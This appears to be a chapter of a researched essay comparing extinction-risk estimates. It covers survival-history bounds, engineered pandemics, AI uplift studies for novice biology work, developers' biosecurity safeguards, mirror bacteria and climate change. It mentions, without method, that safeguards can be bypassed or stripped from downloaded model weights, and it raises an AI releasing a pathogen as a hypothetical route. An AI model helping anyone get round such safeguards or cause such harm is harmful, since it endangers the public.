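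*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of ending the species in each century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 500 million. The natural risk must therefore be much lower than 1% per century.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, made this argument precise. If the yearly risk *μ* is constant, then

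*chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)*

A species with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so any higher risk can be treated as practically ruled out. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance is 1 in 10, so a higher risk is unlikely but possible. Applied to the roughly 2 million years since the genus *Homo* originated, the same one-in-ten test gives a yearly limit of 1 in 870,000, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. These limits cover all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones, so the risk from disease cannot exceed them.

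One objection is that a long history of survival may be less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be here to do the calculation if humanity had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to develop science. If extinction rates were high, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so unusually quickly and would look back on a short history, but ours is long. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias less than doubles the limits. The correction could be much larger if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, but they find that implausible.

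The limits also assume that the risk has not grown, but the risk from disease may have, because aeroplanes can now carry an infection around the world in a day. The review *Extinction of the human species* cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that humanity's long record of survival does not reflect the fragility of modern civilisation. But the increase would have to be very large to matter much. For natural disease to have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the tightest limit.

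Modern travel also reduces the risk in one way. The worst known epidemics struck people with no immunity to diseases that were already common elsewhere. European diseases killed perhaps 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, and 98% of one people, the Western Abenaki, though some survived. Williams reports that a team in the 2022 forecasting tournament thought a repeat would now require a new pathogen, because travel has already spread the old ones.

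### Why the limit doesn't apply to engineered pandemics

Our ancestors survived plagues but never faced an engineered pathogen, so their survival is no evidence about that danger, just as it is no evidence about nuclear weapons.

In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained why he rated engineered pandemics about 300 times as dangerous as natural ones. He put the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 per century because the survival argument allows little more than that for all natural causes combined. He wasn't sure whether modern life had made natural disease more or less dangerous overall, so he left the figure near that limit. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 because someone may be trying to kill people. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, and it favours killing the host only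 when that helps the pathogen spread. A weapons programme or a cult might aim for deaths directly.

That explains why the estimate for engineered pandemics should be higher, but not why it should be 1 in 30 instead of 1 in 300 or 1 in 3,000. Assessors have an upper limit for the risk from natural pandemics, but to estimate the risk from engineered ones, they have to judge what people will be able to do in the coming decades, who will want to do it, and whether anyone will stop them.

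### The evidence before 2020

In 2001 researchers reported that a genetically modified mousepox virus killed all the mice it infected, and that a vaccine no longer protected them. Mousepox doesn't infect people, and the researchers meant no harm, but the result showed that a laboratory could make a disease much deadlier than its natural form. People who study biological risks have cited it ever since.

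Millett and Snyder-Beattie report in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) that at least one country was running a biological weapons programme in most years of the twentieth century. They found no evidence that any of these programmes sought a weapon capable of ending humanity. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did want to cause human extinction and looked for biological weapons for this purpose, but it lacked the ability.

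Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction in three ways. They first used the 2008 Oxford survey, taking its median for natural pandemics as the low end and its median for engineered pandemics as the high end.

Their next estimate used a risk assessment of laboratory research on dangerous pathogens, which put the yearly chance that an accident in the United States sets off a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, and multiplied it by four because they assumed that three quarters of such research takes place in other countries. They assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe.

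Finally, they extrapolated from past wars and terrorist attacks. Deadlier attacks are rarer, and their frequency roughly follows a power law. For biological and chemical terrorism, the chance that an attack kills more than *N* people is roughly *N*^−0.5, or about 1 in 70,000 for 5 billion deaths. If there is one attack a year, and an attack on that scale has a 10% chance of leading to extinction, the risk of extinction is about 1 in 700,000 a year. They did a similar calculation for wars.

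| Method | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05% to 2% |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Extrapolation from wars | 0.005% |
| Extrapolation from terrorism | 0.014% |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest, but it is the survey's median, so it does not independently support the survey. The methods based on historical records or accident rates give at most 0.014%, less than a hundredth of the survey's figure for engineered pandemics.

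The low figures are also uncertain. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary", and replacing it with 1 in 100 would raise the top of the laboratory range to 0.8%. The terrorism estimate extrapolates from small attacks to one a billion times deadlier than the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also point out that historical data leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced weapons much easier to build.

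They deliberately chose cautious assumptions to find out whether reducing the risk would be worth the money even if the risk was tiny. They concluded that it would be, at least for anyone who counts the lives of future generations. A funder can therefore give engineered pandemics a high priority without accepting an estimate anywhere near Ord's.

### Whether COVID-19 changed the estimates

COVID-19 was unsurprising given the earlier estimates. The median respondent in 2008 had given a 60% chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people before 2100. *Global health 2050* counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, all far less deadly than COVID-19. People who already expected another serious pandemic therefore had little reason to raise their estimates after COVID-19.

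The table compares medians from the 2008 survey with those from the end of the 2022 tournament. "Catastrophe" means at least a billion deaths in the 2008 column, and the death of more than 10% of people (about 800 million) within five years in the other two columns.

| Before 2100 | 2008 survey | 2022 biology specialists | 2022 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic, catastrophe | 5% | 0.85% | 1% |
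| Engineered pandemic, catastrophe | 10% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Natural pandemic, extinction | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pandemic, extinction | 2% | 1% | 0.01% |

Every estimate from 2022 is lower than the corresponding one from 2008, even though the 2022 threshold for a catastrophe was easier to reach. COVID-19 can't explain the drop, since the estimates for AI and nuclear war also fell. A more likely explanation is that different people made the estimates. Still, if the pandemic had greatly raised people's fear of extinction, the 2022 estimates would probably show some sign of it.

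Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. COVID-19 killed about 0.3%, so it would not have qualified. Most teams thought that history implied a yearly chance of 0.3% to 0.35%, or 20–24% by 2100. Yet for natural pathogens the median superforecaster gave 3.63% and the median specialist 8.14%. Williams reports that forecasters mostly cited better medicine as their reason for going below the historical rate, and one mentioned faster vaccine development. What they had learned from COVID-19 may therefore have reassured them about natural disease as much as it frightened them.

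Estimates this small are also unstable. Both groups' medians for extinction from a natural pandemic fell about tenfold between the tournament's opening and closing surveys, a bigger change than the difference between the estimates of the 2008 respondents and the 2022 specialists. Williams notes that the fall remains among people who answered both surveys, so dropouts did not cause it.

Ord finished *The Precipice* before the COVID-19 outbreak, and it came out in March 2020. On launch day, an extract about pandemics was the most-read article on *The Guardian*'s American site.

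### Ord's assessment in 2024

In February 2024, Ord revisited the risks and said that COVID-19 had not been an existential risk but had exposed weaknesses that could matter in a worse pandemic. In his book, he had expected humanity to unite against a clear and present danger. It did so for a few months before the response split along existing political and national lines. He had also thought highly of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control, but judged that neither had lived up to its reputation. One explanation he had heard was that their skills had faded over decades of little use.

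People working on biosecurity had expected governments to overspend in a panic and then lose interest. According to Ord, governments didn't even panic. Britain spent disappointingly little on defences against future pandemics, and the United States did worse.

The best news was how quickly vaccines were developed. Before 2020, vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, and experts expected one for COVID-19 to take at least two, but several were ready within a year. Ord was also hopeful about two more kinds of protection. One is reading all the genetic material in a sample, such as waste water, which could reveal a new pathogen before doctors recognise the disease. The other is cleaner indoor air, through better filters and ultraviolet light that kills germs. Both should work against unfamiliar pathogens, require little change in people's behaviour, and be of little use to an attacker.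 But they can reduce the risk only if somebody pays to install them, and low spending was one of his main complaints.

How much the vaccines lowered the risk of extinction depends on whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate, because an attacker might plan a way to defeat a vaccine. For this reason, Millett and Snyder-Beattie had assumed that bringing health systems up to international standards would prevent 20% of the deaths from ordinary biological attacks but only 1% of the existential risk. If that is roughly right, the vaccines developed in 2020 mostly reduced the natural risk, which was already tiny.

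The origin of the virus was unsettled. Ord thought it "very plausibly" escaped from a laboratory doing well-meant but risky research on bat coronaviruses, and said credible investigations were about evenly split. Pathogens do sometimes escape from laboratories. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British research site through a badly maintained pipe, and escaped again two weeks after the site regained its licence. Ord was surprised that people seemed so indifferent to the possibility that one laboratory had caused millions of deaths, and that this kind of research continued much as before.

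If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, it would count as a human-caused pandemic rather than a natural one, and accidents would look considerably more dangerous. Estimates of extinction risk would change much less. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues in 2020 that he didn't think much of the risk came from research that alters pathogens, because the altered pathogens were not very different from wild ones. He was more worried about weapons.

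Ord found "no clear direction for the overall risk" from pandemics. This is a reasonable conclusion from mixed evidence, but it combines natural and engineered pandemics. The vaccines suggest a lower risk from natural pandemics, while the spread of biotechnology suggests a higher risk from engineered ones.

### How AI might change the risk

Ord also thought language models would speed up the trend toward cheaper and easier biotechnology unless developers removed the relevant abilities from the models. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but as more people become able to, it becomes more likely that one of them will.

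In the July 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimated that AI able to match a top team of virologists would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, this was one of thirteen assumptions about AI's abilities, and the generalist forecasters answered similarly.

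In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case, but at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. This doesn't mean the risk had already risen fivefold. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to pass the test early may imagine a world in which AI is advancing surprisingly fast in every way, and give a high estimate of the risk in that world as a whole. A written test also can't measure whether an amateur could do the practical work.

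In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do practical biology work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. About half could use the internet and leading AI models without their usual safety filters, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Pooling the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a small disadvantage to a 2.6-fold gain.

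Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI would succeed. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and the rest left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

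Forecasters had therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass tests of knowledge, and overestimated how much it would help a beginner with laboratory work. The trial's result may not hold for later models, which are much more capable than the mid-2025 models it used. The forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, they would put the yearly risk at 0.7%.

The baseline of 0.3% a year may be too low. It implies about one such epidemic every 330 years, but if COVID-19 came from a laboratory, there has been at least one within living memory. In late 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a crowd forecast of a 7% chance that bioengineering would cause a major biological event before 2030. That is nearly 2% a year, although the question also covered diseases of animals and crops.

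All these studies concern disasters that could be hundreds of times smaller than COVID-19. If AI raised the chance of every kind of engineered pandemic fivefold, the tournament specialists' 1% estimate for extinction from an engineered pandemic would become 5% and exceed their colleagues' 3% for AI. But AI probably helps beginners more than it helps a well-funded weapons programme, and beginners are the least likely to cause extinction. An assessor would also have to decide whether to count a pandemic that someone causes with AI's help as an engineered pandemic or as an AI risk.

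### Developers' safeguards since 2025

AI companies began to act on the possibility that their models could help novices acquire biological weapons before anyone had settled how large that risk was. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter precautions than it had used for any earlier model. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), one reason was that the company's own trials had found notable gains for novices on tasks related to acquiring such weapons. Earlier trials of this kind had often had only eight to ten participants. In July 2025 OpenAI introduced similar protections for its ChatGPT agent, which it decided to treat as highly capable in biology as a precaution.

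These measures affect the estimates. The trial by Hong and colleagues used models without safety filters, so it measured what the technology could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it. The drop to 0.4% in the forecasting study assumed a law on DNA orders, which only governments can pass, so one company's policy could not produce it alone. When experts considered protections for the models themselves, they also assumed that developers would keep the weights of the most capable models (the numbers that make a model work) private. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards.

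### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about a hypothetical organism, the mirror bacterium. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things consistently use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and that natural predators might be unable to eat it. It could then spread with little to stop it. According to the New York Times (2024), a 299-page technical report accompanied the warning.

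Some of the signatories had spent years working towards such organisms. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the remaining steps didn't depend on breakthroughs that might never happen. The group recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Two signatories writing for Think Global Health put the technology 10 to 30 years away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) gave the same range.

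The mirror bacteria scenario resembles grey goo, since both involve something that copies itself and that the living world can't resist. But ordinary bacteria already copy themselves, so a mirror version needs much less new engineering than Drexler's replicators. The people warning about mirror bacteria also included some of those best able to build them, whereas in the early debate about nanotechnology, most chemists with the relevant skills said that the replicators couldn't work.

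Policy proposals followed quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, and regulating the key technologies later. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells (ECOticias, *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life*, 2026). Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, advised the US government to start work on laws and treaties early because they take so long, and not to rely on countermeasures.

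None of the rankings from 2002 to 2023 lists mirror bacteria, and the warning about them included no probability of extinction. The warning could raise future estimates because it adds a route to catastrophe that few assessors had considered, and our ancestors' survival doesn't limit how likely that catastrophe could be. It could also lower them, because it came at least a decade before anyone could build the organism. If researchers and funders hold back from that work, the warning will have reduced the risk.

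### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

The tournament's biology specialists put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic at 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01%. This was the largest ratio between specialists' and superforecasters' estimates for any risk in the tournament. The two groups almost agreed on the risk from a natural catastrophe.

The specialists and superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether an engineered catastrophe that killed at least 10% of humanity would go on to cause extinction. The specialists thought such a catastrophe about four times as likely as the superforecasters did. But the specialists' medians imply that about one in three of these catastrophes would end in extinction, while the superforecasters' medians imply one in 80, a roughly 27-fold difference.

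Although the specialists were more pessimistic overall, they gave lower forecasts than the superforecasters for some of the events that could lead to catastrophe. Williams reports that the specialists expected 0.5 laboratory escapes with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, and the superforecasters 0.68. (The tournament allowed fractions because the origin of an outbreak may stay uncertain, as with COVID-19.) For biological attacks that kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, the specialists' median was zero, while the superforecasters expected 0.15 by states and 0.038 by others. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have considered these narrower forecasts when making their overall estimates, or that the specialists had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. The specialists may also have expected most of the danger to come after 2050, when the technology will be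 easier to use.

Many forecasters doubted that anyone would want such a weapon, since it is hard to aim and may kill the attacker's own side. That is a good argument about governments and most terrorists, but a weaker one about a group that wants everyone dead. How much weight it deserves depends on whether one reasons from past events or from trends in technology. The superforecasters' 0.01% is within the range that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated from past wars, attacks and accident rates. The specialists' 1% is closer to the estimates from the 2008 survey and from Ord, who gave more weight to what people may be able to build.

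The result also depends on which specialists were chosen. The published median comes from seven people. In reply to a reader, Williams explained that the organisers had recruited partly through the effective altruism movement's online forum and through organisations that work on existential risk. The team expected its specialists to be more worried than, for example, attendees at a global health security conference.

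Participants had no chance to discuss extinction from pathogens, so neither group had to answer the other's arguments. Discussion might not have narrowed their disagreement, since it did little to narrow the one about AI. But the people who forecast the laboratory trial moved closer together after seeing its results and one another's estimates. The superforecasters had also predicted the trial best and the virologists worst, which is slight evidence in the superforecasters' favour. The trial tested what beginners can do in eight weeks, but the two groups disagree most about whether the survivors of an engineered pandemic would recover, which no experiment can show.

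## Why climate change stayed low as an extinction risk

Climate change came last on Bostrom's 2002 list, and the 2008 Oxford survey didn't ask about it. Most assessors who have since estimated its chance of ending humanity have put it at 1 in 1,000 or less. They expected it to do enormous harm but leave most people alive.

Ord splits the estimate of climate risk into three questions: how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that carbon will cause, and how much damage the warming will do. An extinction estimate depends on the high end of the range of answers to all three, because hardly anyone thinks 2 or 3°C of warming could kill everyone directly. An economist estimating the average cost of climate change can work mostly with the middle of each range.

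The extremes also multiply. Each doubling of carbon dioxide (CO₂) in the air eventually adds roughly the same amount of warming, which scientists call the climate sensitivity. Before the industrial revolution the air held 278 parts per million (ppm) of CO₂, so

*eventual warming = climate sensitivity × log₂(CO₂ in ppm ÷ 278)*

With a climate sensitivity of 3°C, doubling CO2 to 556 ppm leads to 3°C of warming, and doubling it again to 1,112 ppm leads to 6°C. With a sensitivity of 5°C, the two doublings lead to 10°C. If very high emissions and very high sensitivity each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance of both is 1%. Halving each chance reduces the chance of both to 0.25%. Modest good news about emissions and sensitivity can therefore greatly lower the estimated risk of extreme warming while barely changing the most likely outcome.

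### How much carbon people will emit

Nobody can predict emissions a century ahead, so climate scientists run their models on a few illustrative pathways. For years the pathway with the highest emissions was RCP8.5, which assumed a huge expansion in fossil fuel use, and many of the most alarming forecasts relied on it. By 2024 Ord thought the world was heading somewhere between the two lowest of the four original pathways.

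In 2026 the scientists who design the emissions pathways for the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, dropped the highest one. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) quotes them as saying that such high emissions "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewables, climate policies and recent trends. In the new highest pathway, governments roll back clean energy policy and the world warms by about 3.5°C by 2100, according to Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*. The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* notes that warming could still pass 4°C by 2100, since nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond.

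Climate policy explains only part of the change. RCP8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming by 2100 than the new middle pathway, but in the same post, Hausfather and his co-authors estimate that policy and technology have lowered expected warming by only about 0.7°C. The remaining 1°C was never likely, because RCP8.5 described a worst case even for a world that ignored climate change. In Ord's terms, people's actions lowered the risk only to the extent of the 0.7°C, and the rest corrects an overestimate of where the world was heading.

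Projected warming has also stopped falling. The UN Environment Programme's October 2026 assessment projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Its 2025 projection was also 2.8°C, down from 3.1°C in 2024, although IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* attributes 0.1°C of that drop to changes in method. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C, with a range of about 2.2 to 3.4°C. Global emissions were still 58.4 billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), but their average growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016.

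The risk of extinction depends more on the most carbon the world could emit than on the amount it is most likely to emit. 80,000 Hours' *Climate change* cites an IPCC estimate that fossil fuel deposits contain 18,635 billion tonnes of carbon. Much of it, especially the coal, is impossible to extract. The highest estimate the organisation found for recoverable fuel was 2,860 billion tonnes, and burning all of it would raise CO₂ to about 2,000 ppm.

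That limit may rule out runaway warming, the danger Bostrom ranked last. On Venus, heat evaporated water, the vapour trapped more heat, and the cycle continued until the surface was hot enough to melt lead. Halstead (2022) reports in *Climate change and longtermism* that, in models, CO₂ must reach at least 3,000 ppm to start this process on Earth. If the estimates of recoverable fossil fuel are right, people can't burn enough to reach that level.

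### How much warming the carbon will cause

If nothing else changed, doubling CO₂ would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds change in ways that are hard to model. Climate sensitivity is the warming from doubling CO₂ with these feedbacks included, and for forty years its standard range was 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave about a two-thirds chance that the true value was in that range, which left about a 1 in 6 chance that it was above 4.5°C. Ord thought much of the existential risk from climate change came from the possibility of such high sensitivity.

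In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity to 2.5 to 4°C and put the chance of a value below 5°C at 95%. That leaves about a 1 in 6 chance of a value above 4°C and a 1 in 20 chance of one above 5°C. The chance of a value above 4.5°C, the old upper limit, must lie between those two and is perhaps 1 in 10. That chance therefore fell by something like half, too little to change Ord's rounded figure.

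The narrower range came largely from a 2020 review by Steven Sherwood and colleagues, who combined evidence from the physics of climate feedbacks, temperatures since the industrial revolution, and ancient climates. All three gave similar values, and their errors were mostly unrelated. How much the Earth cooled in the last ice age was strong evidence against a sensitivity above 4.5°C.

Some climate scientists dispute that evidence. In 2023 James Hansen, who had warned the US Congress about global warming in 1988, and several colleagues published an estimate of 4.8°C. They argued that the ice age had been colder than many earlier studies found, so the climate must be more sensitive to greenhouse gases. They also argued that air pollution had been hiding more warming than the IPCC assumed, and that recent cuts in pollution from ships had begun to reveal it. Michael Mann, another prominent climate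 scientist, replied that their conclusions were well outside the mainstream.

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the best-known argument that scientists have neglected the worst cases, also gives a high figure, citing the IPCC for an 18% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. That is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's own range, which leaves only about an 18% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4°C. The figure is close to what Sherwood and colleagues found in the most pessimistic check of their own result.

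If Hansen is right, eventual warming would be 60% higher than with the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C. As a crude calculation, raising Climate Action Tracker's 2.7°C by 60% gives 4.3°C. This overstates the change by 2100, since the oceans take centuries to warm fully, but the world would still be far more dangerous. Reaching the temperatures that people discuss as a possible cause of extinction would take much higher emissions as well.

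### How much damage the warming will do

80,000 Hours tried to work out the worst case for warming. In one modelling study, the low clouds that shade large parts of the oceans break up at about 1,300 ppm of CO₂, which adds 8°C to the warming up to that point. Many scientists think the model is too simple, but nobody has ruled the effect out. If it happened, the world might warm by about 13°C in total within decades. 80,000 Hours took this to be roughly the most warming that could happen too quickly for people to adapt.

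Even if the world warmed by 13°C and all the polar ice melted, much of the land would stay dry and cool enough to live on, and people could still grow food in many places. The damage would still be enormous. At 11 or 12°C of warming, most of the places where people now live would at times be too hot and humid for the body to cool itself. At 13°C, working outdoors would be impossible for most of the year in the tropics and about half the year in regions that are now temperate. Farming would probably fail in India and similar climates. The melted ice would raise the sea by about 80 metres over many centuries and flood fifty of the world's major cities. One expert told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of millions of people would die in such a world.

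Halstead also notes that average temperatures have several times been more than 17°C higher than today without killing all life, though a climate that animals can survive may not suit crops such as wheat. He adds that hot or rapidly warming periods have not been associated with ecological disaster in the past 145 million years. Kemp and colleagues, by contrast, write that climate change played a part in all five of the great mass extinctions. Both statements can be true, because four of the five happened more than 145 million years ago and the fifth followed an asteroid impact. Kemp and colleagues also warn that people are now adding carbon to the air at a rate unprecedented in the geological record. If so, past warm periods are an imperfect guide to the effects of current warming.

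Halstead built several models of direct extinction from climate change and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. 80,000 Hours guessed it was below 1 in 1,000,000. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because 80,000 Hours thanks Halstead for his comments and recommends his work.

Estimates this low are also only credible if the argument behind them is very unlikely to be wrong. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, combined with a 1 in 10 chance of extinction if it does, would alone create a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten times Halstead's figure. 80,000 Hours answers that Sherwood and colleagues' separate lines of evidence are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so unknown effects should mostly cancel out. That is a good answer about temperature, but it is much less informative about how societies would behave on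 a planet 6 or 10°C warmer, which nobody has observed.

### The argument of *Climate Endgame*

Kemp and colleagues argue that too few people have studied the worst cases for anyone to be confident about them, and they don't estimate the probability of extinction. A text analysis of IPCC reports found that the reports discuss warming of at least 3°C less often than its likelihood warrants. Kemp and colleagues attribute this to international targets of 1.5 and 2°C, which steer research towards lower temperatures, and to climate scientists' habit of avoiding drama.

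The group also objects to treating climate change as a single event that people either survive or don't. Climate change could start wars, help diseases spread, and cause shortages of food and water in several countries at once, each making the others harder to handle. The chance in any year that the four main maize-producing regions lose more than a tenth of their harvest rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. One map in the paper compares the areas where extreme heat will spread by about 2070 with today's unstable states, the capitals of nuclear powers and the laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens.

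Climate change might also make it harder to recover from another disaster. In the three-factor breakdown of risk, it would then raise the chance that a nuclear war or pandemic leads to extinction, even if it played no part in causing the war or pandemic. Halstead accepts this point. 80,000 Hours adds that by the time the world was hot enough to worry about, people would probably have burned the easily available fossil fuels, leaving survivors without the energy source that powered the first industrial revolution.

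Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that scientists already give catastrophe plenty of attention. The high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 and its successor made up about half of all mentions of scenarios in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts. They also objected to the pathway behind Kemp and colleagues' maps, which assumes heavy coal use in 2100 and no climate policy. On what they considered a more plausible high pathway, warming would reach 2.1 to 3.5°C by 2100 and shrink the world economy by roughly 2 to 15%, but average incomes in most countries would still more than double. They warned that fear of catastrophe can also do harm, as when predictions of overpopulation encouraged several governments to adopt forced sterilisation.

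In their *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues accepted that emissions on the highest pathways looked unlikely, but argued that the world could reach the same temperatures if the climate responds more strongly than expected, or if people keep emitting after 2100, where most projections stop. They also said that counting mentions of a pathway is a poor way to measure how well researchers have studied catastrophe. This seems right, because a researcher can run a crop model at 5°C of warming without asking how a nuclear-armed government would respond to crop failure.

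Their main point was that catastrophe doesn't require extreme warming. They listed five things that could go wrong: emissions, the climate's response, the direct impacts, the fragility of societies, and the way people react. If each has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, then

*chance of catastrophe = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%*

The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. High emissions don't kill anyone unless the climate responds and people fail to cope. If a catastrophe needed all five failures, and they were independent, its chance would be 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. The true chance is presumably between these figures, because one failure makes others more likely. The 99% was also an illustration, and the result concerns catastrophe; extinction would need further steps. The group elsewhere defines catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of humanity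 along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply.

### What happens to the ranking if indirect effects count

Halstead tried to estimate the indirect danger by modelling the chance that climate change leads to a war between great powers. He thought the most plausible route was that damaged harvests cause civil conflict, which then spreads across borders. He could see this contributing to a war between India and Pakistan or India and China, but could hardly see it contributing to one between the United States and either Russia or China. His best guess for the indirect existential risk was 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get his estimate above 1 in 1,000. He acknowledged that many of the model's inputs had almost no research behind them.

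80,000 Hours arrived at 1 in 10,000 more simply, by starting from its guess for the direct risk of extinction and supposing that the indirect risk was at most a few orders of magnitude higher. An online discussion, *Climate change problem profile*, quotes another version of the page that gave 1 in 1,000. Despite this tenfold difference, both versions rated nuclear war and pandemics as more than ten times likelier than climate change to cause extinction, which suggests that the organisation was much surer of the ranking than of the figures.

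Hilton, who wrote the page, later defended the 1 in 10,000 on the grounds that the indirect scenarios need many rare things to happen together, and that a large catastrophe is still a long way from an existential one. In the same discussion he estimated the direct risk from nuclear war at 1 in 10,000 and its indirect risk at 1 in 1,000. Together with the guess for direct climate risk, his figures show how the method of counting can change the order:

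| What the estimate includes | Climate change | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Direct risk only | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Indirect effects for climate change only | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Indirect effects for both | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 900 |

Climate change ranks as high as nuclear war only if an estimate includes its indirect effects but leaves out those of nuclear war. When indirect effects are included for both, nuclear war again ranks higher, though the gap narrows from a factor of 100 to about 11.

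With Ord's numbers, climate change could move up more easily. If it also contributed to just 1% of his total risk of 1 in 6, its figure would rise from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 375. That would put it above nuclear war, with which it is tied, if indirect effects were counted only for climate change. To match his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, it would have to be responsible for about a fifth of all existential risk. Because AI accounts for most of his total, climate change would probably have to make an AI catastrophe much more likely too, perhaps by leaving governments too divided to regulate the technology.

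The rankings also depend on which cause each death is assigned to. If a drought leads India and Pakistan into a nuclear war, most lists count the victims under nuclear war, much as forecasters may count deaths from AI-designed nanotechnology under AI. A list with one cause per entry can't show how much of the danger from war depends on the climate. Researchers who study risk as a system make this objection to the rankings in general.

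### Why business and public lists put the environment first

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, publishes a very different ranking. For its *Global Risks Report* of January 2026, it surveyed more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and other organisations. For the next ten years, they ranked extreme weather first, biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse second, and critical changes to the Earth's natural systems third. Harmful outcomes of AI came fifth.

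Respondents to the survey rate how severe each risk's impact is likely to be. A global risk only has to harm a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources, and the survey has no separate category for a disaster that kills everyone. Its ten-year horizon is also too short for most of the dangers that dominate estimates for the century. The survey's own rankings depend on the horizon too. Over two years, respondents put economic conflict between states first and extreme weather fourth.

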